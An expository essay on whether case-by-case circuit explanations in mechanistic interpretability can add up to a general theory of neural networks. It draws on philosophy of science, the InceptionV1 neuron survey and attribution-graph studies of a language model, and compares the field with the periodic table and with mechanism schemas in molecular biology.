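# Whether case-by-case mechanistic explanations of neural networks add up to a general theory

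## What a circuit explanation is and what a theory would add

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a trained neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts and operations that cause it. Its typical result is a circuit, a set of connected parts of the network that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers have described circuits that add numbers modulo a prime, continue repeated sequences of text and detect curves in images. Most of these results concern one network or a handful. Researchers disagree about whether such results add up to a general theory of neural networks or only to a collection of well-studied cases.

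Mechanistic interpretability exists because nobody designs the inner workings of a neural network. Engineers choose its overall layout and training data, and an automatic procedure sets the numbers inside it. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, this leaves researchers in an odd position. They can read every number in the network, repeat any computation exactly and alter any part, yet they often cannot say how the network solves its task.

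### Neural networks in brief

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum. One common rule keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights stay the same once training ends. A neuron's output is called its activation, and it depends on the input given to the network. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as its input.

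Most language models use a design called the transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back in, so later layers can use what earlier ones produced. Neurons work on one token position at a time, while attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head calculates how much weight to give the tokens up to that point and brings over information from them in those proportions.

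Training sets the weights by a method called gradient descent. The weights start out random. A program runs the network on examples, measures the error, and calculates for each weight whether a small increase or decrease would reduce the error. It then shifts every weight slightly in the better direction and repeats the process many times.

Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the representations and algorithm that achieve it, and the physical or software medium that runs the algorithm. The weights belong to the medium, so knowing all of them is knowledge of the medium. A circuit explanation describes the representations and the algorithm.

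### Features, circuits and how to test them

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a curved edge at a certain angle. Sometimes a single neuron represents a single feature, but in general a feature corresponds to a direction, a weighted combination of the activations of many neurons. Directions matter because individual neurons are often ambiguous. For example, one neuron in a well-studied image network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

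A circuit links features together. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) represents the whole network as a graph G = (V, E), with neurons as the nodes V and weighted connections as the edges E, and defines a circuit as a subgraph C = (V_C, E_C) that performs a coherent computation. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), researchers find a circuit by breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and checking them.

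An invented network shows how the checking works. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and it should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Between input and output sit two neurons:

p = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
q = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
output = p + q

The circuit claim is that p responds when only the first input is on, q responds when only the second is on, and the output adds p and q.

Ablation means switching off or replacing part of a network to see what depends on it. If the claim is right, forcing p to zero should make the output wrong for the input (1, 0) and for no other input, and it does. This shows that the answer for (1, 0) depends on p. The other standard check swaps activations between inputs. We run the network on (1, 0) and store the value of p, which is 1. Then we run it on (0, 0), but replace p's value with the stored one. The output changes from 0 to 1, as if only the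 first input were on, which shows that p carries the information the claim attributes to it.

Now consider a second network for the same task:

r = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
s = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
output = r − 2s

This network counts how many inputs are on and subtracts a correction when both are on. Its outputs match the first network's on every input, but the two behave differently under ablation.

| Input | Correct output | First network without p | Second network without s |
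|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. The counting story is behaviourally faithful to the first network but not explanatorily faithful.

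The same procedure applies to language models, though the parts are larger. A researcher might run a model on "The capital of Italy is", store the output of one attention head, and insert it into a run on "The capital of France is". If the model then favours "Rome" over "Paris", the head carried information about the country.

Even when such tests succeed, they cover only the network tested. A complete and correct account of the first toy network would not let us predict whether a third network, trained on the same task from a different random start, would subtract or count.

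### The three claims of "Zoom In"

The field's founding hypotheses include an answer to that problem. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims, based mainly on long study of an image-recognition network called InceptionV1:

1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, and researchers can study and understand these rigorously.
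3. Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. This is the universality claim.

The evidence for the first two was detailed. The main example was a family of neurons that detect curves, each at its own angle. When the researchers generated images to activate these neurons as strongly as possible, they got curves. When they rotated an image, one detector stopped responding as the next became active. The connections also fit this explanation. The weights from an earlier curve detector to a later one at the same angle form a curve of positive values, surrounded by small negative or zero values. Finally, in a test that would be hard to pass with a wrong explanation, the researchers set the weights of a small replacement circuit by hand, following their account of the algorithm, and its neurons behaved much like the originals.

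Olah and colleagues had much less evidence for universality, and they called it anecdotal. They had seen two simple visual features, curve detectors and neurons that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in each of four image networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). To show that circuits also recur, they would have had to find matching features across several layers of several models and then find the same pattern of weights between those features. They had not yet done this.

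According to the essay, if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of visual features and use it on every new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. The essay also considered intermediate cases, in which only some lessons carry over between models. It labelled its three claims speculative and compared them with the three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, two of which survive in modern biology and one of which was badly wrong.

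Six years later, there is still little comparative work. Most circuit studies examine one model, and often one saved copy of it, according to *Position* (2026), a paper urging more research on training. When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, they typically do not know whether it also exists in the next larger version or in a copy trained from another random start. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same criticism and warns that the field could remain a set of "elegant but limited demonstrations". Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the weak point is reasoning more than tools, and they propose five principles for turning local findings into cumulative knowledge of mechanisms.

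### Three ideas of what a theory is

Whether circuits could add up to a theory depends partly on what a theory is, and philosophers of science have given different answers.

The syntactic view, the oldest of the three views considered here, treats a theory as a set of laws and their deductive consequences. It grew out of the Vienna Circle in the early twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Structure of Scientific Theories* (2015) describes such a theory as axioms, laws and theorems, plus sentences that tie its terms to things one can measure. Newton's laws are the usual example, since Kepler's laws of planetary motion follow from them. By this standard, circuit research has no theory. It would need laws about quantities such as network size and the statistics of the training data, from which the circuits would have to follow. It would also need a fixed rule for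 deciding when a set of activations counts as a feature, which is hard to give for cases like the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. The circuits discovered so far would be data for such a theory.

On the semantic view, more things count as theories. Its supporters, among them Patrick Suppes and Ronald Giere, identify a theory with a family of models. In *Testing Theoretical Hypotheses*, Giere says that a model defines a type of system and by itself makes no claim about the world. A hypothesis is the claim that a real system fits the model, and a theory is the broader claim that one or more kinds of system do. In the toy case, the equations for p and q are a model. "This trained network works that way" is a hypothesis. "Networks of this size, trained on this task, either subtract or count" would be a very small theory.

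On this view, a collection of circuit models may already be a theory, or most of one, though it may lack a statement of which networks each model fits. Giere does not require many instances, since geology is a science although its models describe a single Earth. This offers less reassurance for research on AI models, because companies replace their models within months, while the Earth remains available to study. Giere (2004), in *How Models Are Used to Represent Reality*, also describes a mature family of models, in which general principles serve as templates and specific conditions fill them in. For example, adding the condition that force is proportional to displacement, F = −kx, to Newton's principles gives a model that applies to a pendulum with a small swing, a weight on a spring, the end of a beam and a molecule of two atoms. Circuit research would have an equivalent if one description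 covered circuits in networks that otherwise had little in common.

Philip Kitcher argues in *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure* (1989) that science explains by deriving many conclusions from few patterns of argument. A pattern is an argument with blanks and instructions for filling them. "Organisms homozygous for A develop P" is one line of such a pattern, where A stands for a gene variant and P for a trait. Patterns must also be stringent, which means they tightly restrict what can fill the blanks. Otherwise unification would be too easy, since a pattern like "The network does B because it contains a circuit that computes B" fits every network but explains nothing.

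Kitcher's account also gives a reason not to rely on case studies alone. Suppose a city records about 1.04 male births for every female birth over a century. In principle, someone could trace the causes of each birth separately. Kitcher holds that this would miss the explanation for the ratio, which is that natural selection favours roughly equal numbers at reproductive age and more males die before reaching it. By the same reasoning, a thousand correct circuit analyses could leave out why the networks share a circuit.

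The account has a known weakness in how it handles causes. Newton's laws can be used to calculate the planets' future positions from their present ones or, just as simply, their present positions from their future ones. Yet most people regard only the first calculation as an explanation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* notes. Circuit research is strong on causes, because ablations and swaps show directly which part affects which, but it is short of patterns that apply again and again.

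### Four tests for a general result

Four questions can be put to any finding about circuits without first settling which of these philosophers is right.

**Transfer** is whether a result holds for networks not yet examined. Every conception of theory above requires some transfer, except in a science with only one object. Curve detectors transfer fairly well, at least among image networks. Transfer depends heavily on the level of description, because an algorithm can carry over to another network even when the wiring does not. *Position* describes a case in which the high-level mechanism stayed the same while the particular neurons involved changed considerably, and cites other settings in which even the high-level mechanism varied.

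**Does the result predict what researchers will find before they open the network?** Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether a successful forecast counts for more than a fact explained afterwards. Giere traces the dispute from Christiaan Huygens, who in 1690 gave special weight to predicting new phenomena, to John Maynard Keynes, who thought the special virtue of prediction imaginary. Circuit researchers have a practical reason to side with Huygens, because someone who has already seen the activations has great freedom in choosing labels for them, and a forecast made beforehand removes that freedom. Researchers can already safely predict, for example, that the first layer of an image network trained on natural photographs will contain detectors for simple striped patterns at various angles. Requiring a forecast before the network is opened is a stricter test than that of Sharkey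 and colleagues, who define understanding partly as the ability to predict a network's behaviour from knowledge of its mechanisms, since that knowledge may come from having opened the network.

**Derivation** is the test of whether a result follows from architecture, data and training. A regularity across a hundred networks might still be an accident of how people trained them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that interpretability research has mostly described the mechanisms networks learn, and that much remains to be explained about why they form. It proposes that circuit research supply the phenomena and that a mathematical theory, which it calls learning mechanics, explain them. Derivation is the most demanding of the tests, and a result that passes it would probably also pass the test of transfer, because the derivation would identify the conditions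 a new network has to meet.

A general theory should specify where it fails. Even in physics, simple laws have exceptions. Giere rejects protecting them with a vague "other things being equal", which can reduce a law to the claim that it holds except where it does not. He would keep the simple law as part of a model and specify where the model applies and how accurately. The 2020 universality claim falls short of this standard because it does not specify which features should recur, in which kinds of network, or how close a match counts as "analogous". It is therefore hard to tell how much variation between networks would refute it.

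## Cataloguing as a stage of science

A research field can produce many correct descriptions and still have no theory. *Position* makes this complaint about mechanistic interpretability, calling most of its work "fundamentally descriptive". An older version of the complaint is that such work is only natural history. *(Re)Integrating classical natural history approaches into contemporary field primatology* defines natural history as collecting, describing and classifying natural objects by direct observation, without needing a formal hypothesis first.

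The label "cataloguing" fits circuit research only loosely, because researchers experiment on networks as well as observe them. Ablating part of a network reveals causes in a way that examining a collection of specimens does not. The complaint therefore has to be that the descriptions stay separate, so that a hundred of them tell us little about the next network. Whether that is a serious fault depends on whether collecting descriptions usually leads to a general theory.

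### The remark about stamp collecting

The best-known insult to descriptive science is "All science is either physics or stamp collecting". People usually credit it to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, but Quote Investigator's *Quote Origin* (2015) did not find it in any of his books, articles or interviews. The earliest version it located is in a 1939 book by the physicist J. D. Bernal, published two years after Rutherford's death. Bernal wrote that Rutherford "used to divide science into physics and stamp collecting", but did not quote him directly.

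ConSciCom's *In Defence of 'Stamp Collecting'*, a page from an Oxford project on citizen science, calls Rutherford's remark about stamp collecting apocryphal. He probably did say something of the kind, though nobody knows how seriously. Rutherford's biographer John Campbell, in *Quotes By and About Rutherford*, traces the familiar wording to a 1954 lecture by Patrick Blackett, who was with Rutherford at Cambridge from 1921 to 1933. Blackett may have been repeating something he had read, but he could also have heard Rutherford say it. Campbell considers it a reasonably accurate joke for its time, since chemists and botanists still spent much of their effort classifying things.

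### Collecting before theory

In *The Logic of the Sciences and the Humanities* (1947), the philosopher F. S. C. Northrop divided scientific inquiry into three stages. Researchers first analyse their problem to work out which facts would bear on it. In the second stage, natural history, they observe, describe and classify those facts. In the third, they build a deductive theory, whose basic terms get their meaning from the theory's postulates rather than from anything one can point to. Northrop thought that a science that hurried to the third stage would produce immature theories. On his account, "only natural history" is a fair description of a young science and is a criticism only if the science never moves past that stage.

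Charles Sanders Peirce had described a similar sequence in 1902, in the manuscript *Logic II 43f*. He thought sciences tended to move from description to classification and then to a single law, but that a science could skip classification.

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that all facts seem equally relevant to people who lack a paradigm, his word for the shared framework of concepts, methods and standards that defines legitimate work in a field. They therefore gather facts almost at random and leave out some that later turn out to matter. For example, almost no early author on electricity mentioned that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again.

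Kuhn had in mind the natural histories that followed Francis Bacon's programme. In the *Great Instauration* (1620), Bacon had asked King James to support a natural history "such as philosophy may be built upon". His own largest attempt, *Sylva Sylvarum*, was published shortly after his death in 1626 and has a thousand numbered entries on subjects from sound to the removal of warts. Some entries report his own trials, and he took many others from older books. The collection was popular but led to no theory of any of its subjects. Its entries had no common format, and Bacon grouped them in hundreds, so a reader could not tell what was missing.

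Collecting without a theory can be systematic. In 1997 the historian Friedrich Steinle and the philosopher Richard Burian each described "exploratory experimentation". In Steinle's account, researchers vary many conditions one at a time, see which of them matter, and look for concepts that let them state stable rules. One of his examples is Charles Dufay, who tested the electrical behaviour of one material after another in the 1730s. Dufay found that gold leaf repelled by rubbed glass was attracted to rubbed resin, and concluded that there are two kinds of electricity. Earlier authors had left out this repulsion, but Dufay based a rule on it. Burian's example is the biologist Jean Brachet, who stained many kinds of cells to see where nucleic acids lay. Brachet connected RNA with the making of proteins well before anyone knew the mechanism. Circuit research is closer to Dufay's work than to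 Bacon's, because researchers vary conditions when they switch off parts of a network one by one.

### Two catalogues that fed theories

In *Genera Plantarum* (1737), Carl Linnaeus described the same parts of the flower and fruit for each genus, by number, shape, position and proportion, so botanists could compare the entries. He also sorted species into genera, genera into orders, and orders into classes. His classes were partly artificial because he assigned plants to them mainly by counting stamens. Later botanists regrouped the plants using many traits.

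Species still fell into nested groups after the regrouping, and this was the important regularity. Many separate traits sort living things into roughly the same nested groups, whereas sorting furniture by material gives different groups from sorting it by use. Linnaeus believed that God had created the species. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) explained the nesting by branching descent. Species that separated recently share more traits than species that separated long ago. Gaps in the catalogue mattered less in this case. The gap between reptiles and birds gave no reason to expect intermediate animals until Darwin's theory implied that they had once lived. *Archaeopteryx*, found in a Bavarian quarry in 1861, had feathers like a bird and a long bony tail like a reptile.

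In chemistry, gaps in the catalogue of elements led to predictions before there was a theory. Chemists first needed comparable atomic weights, and after a congress at Karlsruhe in 1860 they increasingly used one consistent scale. In 1869 Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the known elements by weight and saw that their chemical properties recur at intervals. Where the next known element had the wrong properties for its place, he left a gap. For the gap below silicon, he predicted an element with an atomic weight of about 72 and a density of about 5.5 grams per cubic centimetre. Clemens Winkler discovered this element, germanium, in 1886, and it has an atomic weight of 72.6 and a density of 5.3 grams per cubic centimetre.

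Mendeleev could not explain why the properties recur. He also had to put tellurium before iodine, although tellurium is heavier, because otherwise both would have been in the wrong column. In 1913 Henry Moseley bombarded samples of different elements with electrons and measured the X-rays that came off. The frequency ν of the strongest line followed a simple rule:

ν ≈ k(Z − 1)²

Here k is a constant and Z is the element's number in the table. Moseley concluded that Z is the electric charge of the nucleus, counted in units of the electron's charge. Tellurium has a charge of 52 and iodine 53, so ordering by charge puts tellurium before iodine, as their chemical properties had. Niels Bohr and later physicists explained the table's columns by how electrons are arranged around the nucleus. As Campbell notes, Rutherford found the money for Moseley's X-ray experiments, and Bohr had moved to Manchester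 to work with Rutherford. Rutherford may have made the remark about stamps, but his own laboratory benefited greatly from the chemists' catalogue.

### A survey of 1,056 neurons

The nearest thing to such a table for a neural network is a 2020 survey of the first five layers of the image network InceptionV1, by the group that studied curve detectors. The researchers spent at least a little time on each of the 1,056 neurons in these layers. For each one, they generated images that activate it strongly, looked at photographs that do the same, and examined its connections to the layers before and after. They sorted the neurons into families, such as detectors for lines, colour contrast, curves and fur.

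Because the researchers covered these layers in full, they could not pick only the neurons that were easiest to explain. But some neurons later got whole articles, while others got a few minutes of study. The researchers called their neuron families ad hoc and suspected that only some were real groupings. They cited Mendeleev as evidence that organizing phenomena can be worthwhile before anyone has a theory.

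The entries were comparable enough for the researchers to see patterns. A family often contains a dozen neurons that detect the same thing at different angles or in different colours, and similar families seemed to appear in other image networks. Once the researchers had ordered the curve detectors by angle, they could also see that some angles had no detector.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, filled several of these gaps with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary of candidate features. It approximates a list of activations x as

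x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i on that input, which is zero for most features. Gorton showed the network artificial curves at many angles. Some of the new features responded at angles that no single neuron covered.

This resembles the discovery of germanium but is weaker evidence, because Gorton's paper is a short early report of selected examples and does not test a prediction of which detectors would be found. Still, the orderly arrangement of the known detectors made it clear what a missing one would look like.

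Gorton's results also suggest that neurons were partly the wrong units for the survey. One neuron, which the survey could not classify, split into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and edges. Another, which responds to curves at two very different angles, split mainly into two ordinary curve detectors and one that still responded to both angles. This double detector became weaker when Gorton pushed the autoencoder to use fewer features at once. Chemists also started with some wrong units. Antoine Lavoisier's 1789 list of simple substances included lime, which is a compound, and light, but chemists corrected the list and kept using it.

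### Case studies of a language model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger network, Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a replacement for the model's neurons made up of 30 million features, many of which have a recognizable meaning. For each prompt, they traced which features influenced which others, removed the weak links and grouped related features by hand. The resulting diagram of the steps from prompt to answer is called an attribution graph. They treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by changing activations in the original model.

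For example, the model correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph linked features for Dallas to features for Austin both directly and through features for Texas. The researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then output "Sacramento".

These case studies cover far less of their model than the InceptionV1 survey covers of its five layers. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the published cases come from those successes. Lindsey and colleagues call these cases existence proofs and "undoubtedly a biased sample". Even a successful graph captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. It copies the attention heads' behaviour from the original model without explaining it, and it includes error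 terms for whatever the replacement neurons get wrong.

The entries are also harder to compare, since each graph describes a single prompt and depends on grouping by hand. The shared dictionary of features helped the researchers notice that features used for sums also become active in very different texts that require addition. They list other recurring patterns, including a circuit that makes "can't answer" the default response until features for a familiar name suppress it, and the storage of important information at line breaks and punctuation marks. The list is informal, and the researchers suspect, but cannot guarantee, that similar mechanisms operate beyond the cases they studied.

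Gaps are the least reliable part of this catalogue. In about half of the rhyming poems they examined, the researchers found that the model had activated features for candidate rhyme words before starting the second line. In the other half, the model may not have planned its rhymes, or the replacement neurons may have lacked features for the planned words. Mendeleev could treat an empty place in his table as a sign of an undiscovered element, but a gap in this catalogue may only mean that the tool failed to detect something.

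The rhyme result shows that this kind of collecting can correct researchers' expectations. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise its rhymes, and they wanted a method that could surprise them. When the method works, an experienced user can usually see the overall picture within one or two hours. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes methods that find candidate circuits automatically and use language models to label features. Automation will make catalogues larger, but it will not remove the bias in them if the tools keep failing on the same kinds of prompt.

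### Whether the field lacks a paradigm

Lindsey and colleagues call interpretability "a pre-paradigmatic field still in search of the right abstractions", and add that descriptive work has often led to conceptual breakthroughs in biology. There is good evidence that the field is pre-paradigmatic. *Curve Detectors* (2020) studied one family of neurons in depth partly because researchers disagreed about whether networks contain meaningful features.

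Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher, rejected the label in June 2025. According to the blogger elsiejang1's summary in *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, Sharkey argues that the field inherited a complete paradigm from computational neuroscience. This paradigm included the idea that networks represent things in the world, the practice of disabling parts to see what changes, and the view that finding what a neuron represents is a publishable result. Sharkey considers this inheritance somewhat unfortunate because neuroscientists had made limited progress with the paradigm.

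On Sharkey's account, researchers first treated neurons as the basic units, but neurons that respond to unrelated things caused a crisis. From 2022 they explained such neurons by superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. They then used sparse autoencoders to look for those directions, which led to new problems. A larger autoencoder may split a "dog" feature into separate breeds, and a still larger one may split "golden retriever" into puppies and wet dogs, with no natural place to stop. Sharkey proposes breaking up the weights instead of the activations, into components that can be removed without changing the output on inputs where they are not needed. Researchers had not yet shown that this works on large models.

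Sharkey is probably right that the field has a paradigm in Kuhn's sense, since its researchers share methods and standards of success. But a narrower version of the complaint still holds, because they do not agree on a basic unit. Nineteenth-century chemists did not know what atoms were made of, but they could count a substance as an element until somebody broke it down further. The same test would never produce a final list of features, because a larger autoencoder can nearly always break them down further.

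How much the lack of an agreed unit matters depends on what researchers want. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes a recent split between an ambitious camp, which hopes for a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants targeted interventions in particular cases. The pragmatic camp can manage without an agreed unit as long as its interventions work. The paper offers the ambitious camp some encouragement. It notes that mathematical theories of learning have often relied on highly simplified data, and that circuit studies can help correct this by showing how structure in the data shapes what a network learns. The people who explain the circuits may come from outside the field, just as Moseley, a physicist, helped explain the periodic table with X-ray measurements more than forty years after chemists had drawn it up.

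## How biology generalizes from one mechanism to many

Biology has few regularities as strict as the periodic table, but biologists know a great deal about how cells in general make proteins and copy DNA. They learned much of it from a few bacteria, viruses and small animals. Circuit research is more like biology than chemistry, because it also takes apart complicated systems that nobody designed in detail.

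### Mechanisms, sketches and schemas

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" between a set-up condition and an end condition. One of their examples is a channel in a nerve cell's membrane. A change in voltage repels a positively charged, corkscrew-shaped part of the channel protein. This part rotates and opens a pore, so sodium ions flow into the cell. The protein and the ions are entities, while repelling, rotating and flowing are activities. Listing the entities alone would not explain how each stage leads to the next.

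A circuit explanation has the same form. Its entities are neurons, attention heads or directions, and its activities are operations such as adding, comparing and copying.

Biologists rarely find a whole mechanism at once. A mechanism sketch is a description that still has gaps. Darden (2008), in *Mechanisms and Models*, divides these gaps into black boxes, where nobody knows the part or its function, and grey boxes, where researchers know or suspect the function but not what performs it. A mechanism schema has no such gaps. It describes a type of mechanism abstractly, and researchers apply it to a particular case by filling in the parts. The attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku are sketches, because each leaves part of the computation unexplained.

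Early research on protein synthesis shows how a sketch of a mechanism can mislead. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram with an energy source and a location in the cell, but no step that put amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in the right order. James Watson included such a step in his 1954 diagram, adapting an idea of the physicist George Gamow to propose that amino acids fit into differently shaped holes in RNA. His proposal made the process intelligible and agreed with the evidence then available.

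The explanation was also wrong. Most of a cell's RNA is in the ribosomes, the particles where proteins form. By 1958 biologists knew that DNA varies greatly between species but ribosomal RNA hardly does, so ribosomes were unlikely to contain the right holes for each species' proteins. Machamer and colleagues point out that the explanation was still intelligible. A neat account of a circuit may also be intelligible but wrong, which is why researchers test it by ablation.

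### From DNA to protein, and the exception

Watson later summarized protein synthesis as DNA → RNA → protein. To apply this schema, a biologist specifies the activities that the arrows stand for, and then a particular gene. In outline, the cell copies a stretch of DNA into messenger RNA by pairing each DNA letter with an RNA letter (A with U, T with A, G with C, C with G). A ribosome reads the messenger RNA three letters at a time, and for each triplet a transfer RNA brings the matching amino acid. The table shows these steps for a short piece of a human gene for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood.

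| | DNA strand copied | Messenger RNA | Amino acids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual gene | GGA CTC CTC | CCU GAG GAG | proline, glutamate, glutamate |
| One letter changed | GGA CAC CTC | CCU GUG GAG | proline, valine, glutamate |

The second row shows the mutation that causes sickle-cell disease. Someone who knew only the schema and the table of triplets could predict the changed protein from the changed DNA. The same schema works for other genes and, with few exceptions, for other species.

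Retroviruses, such as HIV, are an exception. They store their genes as RNA and use an enzyme, reverse transcriptase, to make DNA from it. EBSCO's *Central dogma of molecular biology* credits Howard Temin and David Baltimore with discovering this enzyme. After the new DNA is inserted into the host's chromosome, the usual process begins, so the schema for retroviruses is RNA → DNA → RNA → protein.

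Biologists kept the original schema but restricted its scope, and wrote a second schema for retroviruses. Darden calls this kind of exception a special-case anomaly. She contrasts it with "monsters", which result from disease or some other abnormality and require no revision of the schema, and with anomalies that turn out to be normal for a wide range of organisms. She recommends deliberately overgeneralizing from a successful result and then narrowing the claim as exceptions appear, because researchers discover its scope by searching for exceptions.

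Francis Crick's original version of the scheme needed less revision than Watson's. According to Asimov Press' *Francis Crick Was Misunderstood*, Crick had drawn RNA → DNA as a dotted line because he thought this transfer was possible but could not assign it a function. His main claim was that information does not pass from protein to protein, RNA or DNA. Reverse transcription did not contradict this claim. The field's broadest generalization thus ruled out some mechanisms and was compatible with several others.

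The two schemas also show that abstraction differs from generality. "RNA → DNA → RNA → protein" contains no more detail than Watson's schema but covers far fewer cases. Leaving out detail therefore isn't enough to make a circuit explanation general, and researchers still have to find out which networks the shorter description fits.

### Generalizing without laws

Machamer and colleagues hold that universal laws rarely, if ever, apply in molecular biology and neurobiology. Ohm's law helps describe nerve signals, but no law describes how proteins bind to DNA. Biologists in these fields sometimes use the word "theory" for a set of schemas arranged in levels, each with its own limited scope. In that sense, explanations of individual neural network circuits could together form a theory without a law that covers all circuits.

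In *Explanation*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen say that researchers generalize by modeling the mechanism in one example, then investigating how similar each new example is and how it varies. Darden works through a case that shows this procedure. In the bacterium *E. coli*, a repressor protein sits on the DNA and blocks the genes for digesting lactose, a milk sugar. When lactose is present, a molecule derived from it binds to the repressor, which falls off, and the genes switch on.

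Biologists then asked how the same bacterium controls the genes for making tryptophan, an amino acid. They started from the same idea, that a small molecule changes how tightly the repressor binds to DNA, but reversed the effect, since the cell needs these genes when tryptophan is scarce. Here the repressor binds tightly to DNA only when it has tryptophan attached. This explanation was correct but incomplete, and only experiments on the new system could show where the similarity ended. Those experiments gave results that repression alone could not account for, so biologists had to add a second control mechanism with no counterpart in the lactose case.

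Levy and Bechtel (2013), in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms*, argue that biologists can sometimes generalize by ignoring what the parts are made of and describing only which parts affect which. Tryptophan, for example, reduces its own production. That loop is enough to explain why the amount stays fairly steady, and a thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady in the same way. Work on network motifs, small wiring patterns that recur in many systems, relies on this kind of abstraction.

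*Are More Details Better?* (Craver and Kaplan, 2020) argues that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that relevance depends on the contrast to be explained. It replies to critics who had accused mechanists of believing that more detail is always better. Even with the molecules left out, the loop explains why the amount of tryptophan stays steady instead of rising without limit. A biologist needs to know how strongly the molecules bind to explain why the amount settles at one level instead of at twice that level. Similarly, an account of what a hundred networks have in common should omit individual weights, although someone explaining why one of those networks fails on a certain input may need them.

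Some philosophers think the contrast with laws is exaggerated. In *Mechanisms, ceteris paribus laws and covering-law explanation*, Cartwright, Pemberton and Wieten (2018) discuss regularities that hold only when nothing interferes. They argue that the usual mechanistic explanations of these regularities are a type of covering-law explanation, which derives a fact from laws and particular conditions. Neural networks fit this view unusually well at the lowest level, because exact equations govern every neuron. But those equations alone are not enough to work out which larger parts and arrangements training will produce, and that problem remains open.

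### Accidents of evolution

John Beatty's *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis* (1995) gives a reason to doubt that biology has laws of its own. Beatty argued that a generalization about living things either belongs to mathematics, physics or chemistry, or describes an outcome of evolution that could have been different. Mendel's first law, that each of a parent's two copies of a gene goes into half of the parent's sperm or eggs, is an example of the second kind. The process that divides the copies evenly is itself a product of evolution, and the division isn't always even. Certain gene variants in mice pass to more than 90% of a male's offspring.

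Beatty distinguished two ways a regularity can be contingent: the conditions that maintain it might change, or evolution might have produced something else from the same starting conditions. Biologists can seldom test the second possibility, but Richard Lenski's long-running experiment comes close to doing so. He started twelve populations of *E. coli* from nearly identical bacteria in 1988. By about 31,000 generations, one population had evolved the ability to live on citrate in the presence of oxygen, and the others had not.

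Circuit researchers can run this kind of test much more easily, by retraining a network on the same data from a different random start and checking whether the same circuit forms. They can test Beatty's two kinds of contingency separately, changing only the random start in one experiment and the data, architecture or training method in another.

In response to arguments like Beatty's, James Woodward argues that explanation does not require laws. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he asks instead whether a generalization is invariant, meaning that it continues to hold when someone intervenes to change the things it relates. Invariance comes in degrees. A spring's force is proportional to its extension until someone stretches it too far, and the rule helps explain springs within that range. Mendel's law likewise holds across many genes, species and environments, even though it evolved and has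 exceptions.

Woodward's account suits networks better than the demand for strict laws does. Image networks develop detectors for striped patterns in their first layer even when researchers change the random starting weights and many details of the design. They probably would not do so if trained on images of random noise. Researchers could change one condition at a time to find out when this generalization holds, and the result would be informative even if the range of conditions were small.

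Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, consider models that leave out almost all the detail of real systems. In one of their examples, identical particles hop between points on a hexagonal grid and collide according to simple rules. Although no real fluid is like this, the model reproduces the way fluids flow through a pipe, fastest in the middle and slowest at the walls. Batterman and Rice argue that the model explains this because of a further mathematical argument that the remaining details make no difference to the large-scale flow, and that sharing some features with real fluids is not enough. Physicists say that systems related in this way belong to the same universality class.

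Povich (2017), in *Model and World*, defends a stricter standard: a model explains a phenomenon only if it gives roughly true information about what the phenomenon depends on. The grid model meets this standard for fluid flow because it accurately represents a few important things, such as the conservation of momentum in collisions. Under either standard, a scientist who uses a small model to explain a large system has to establish which differences between them matter. The same is true of circuit researchers who draw conclusions about large networks from small ones.

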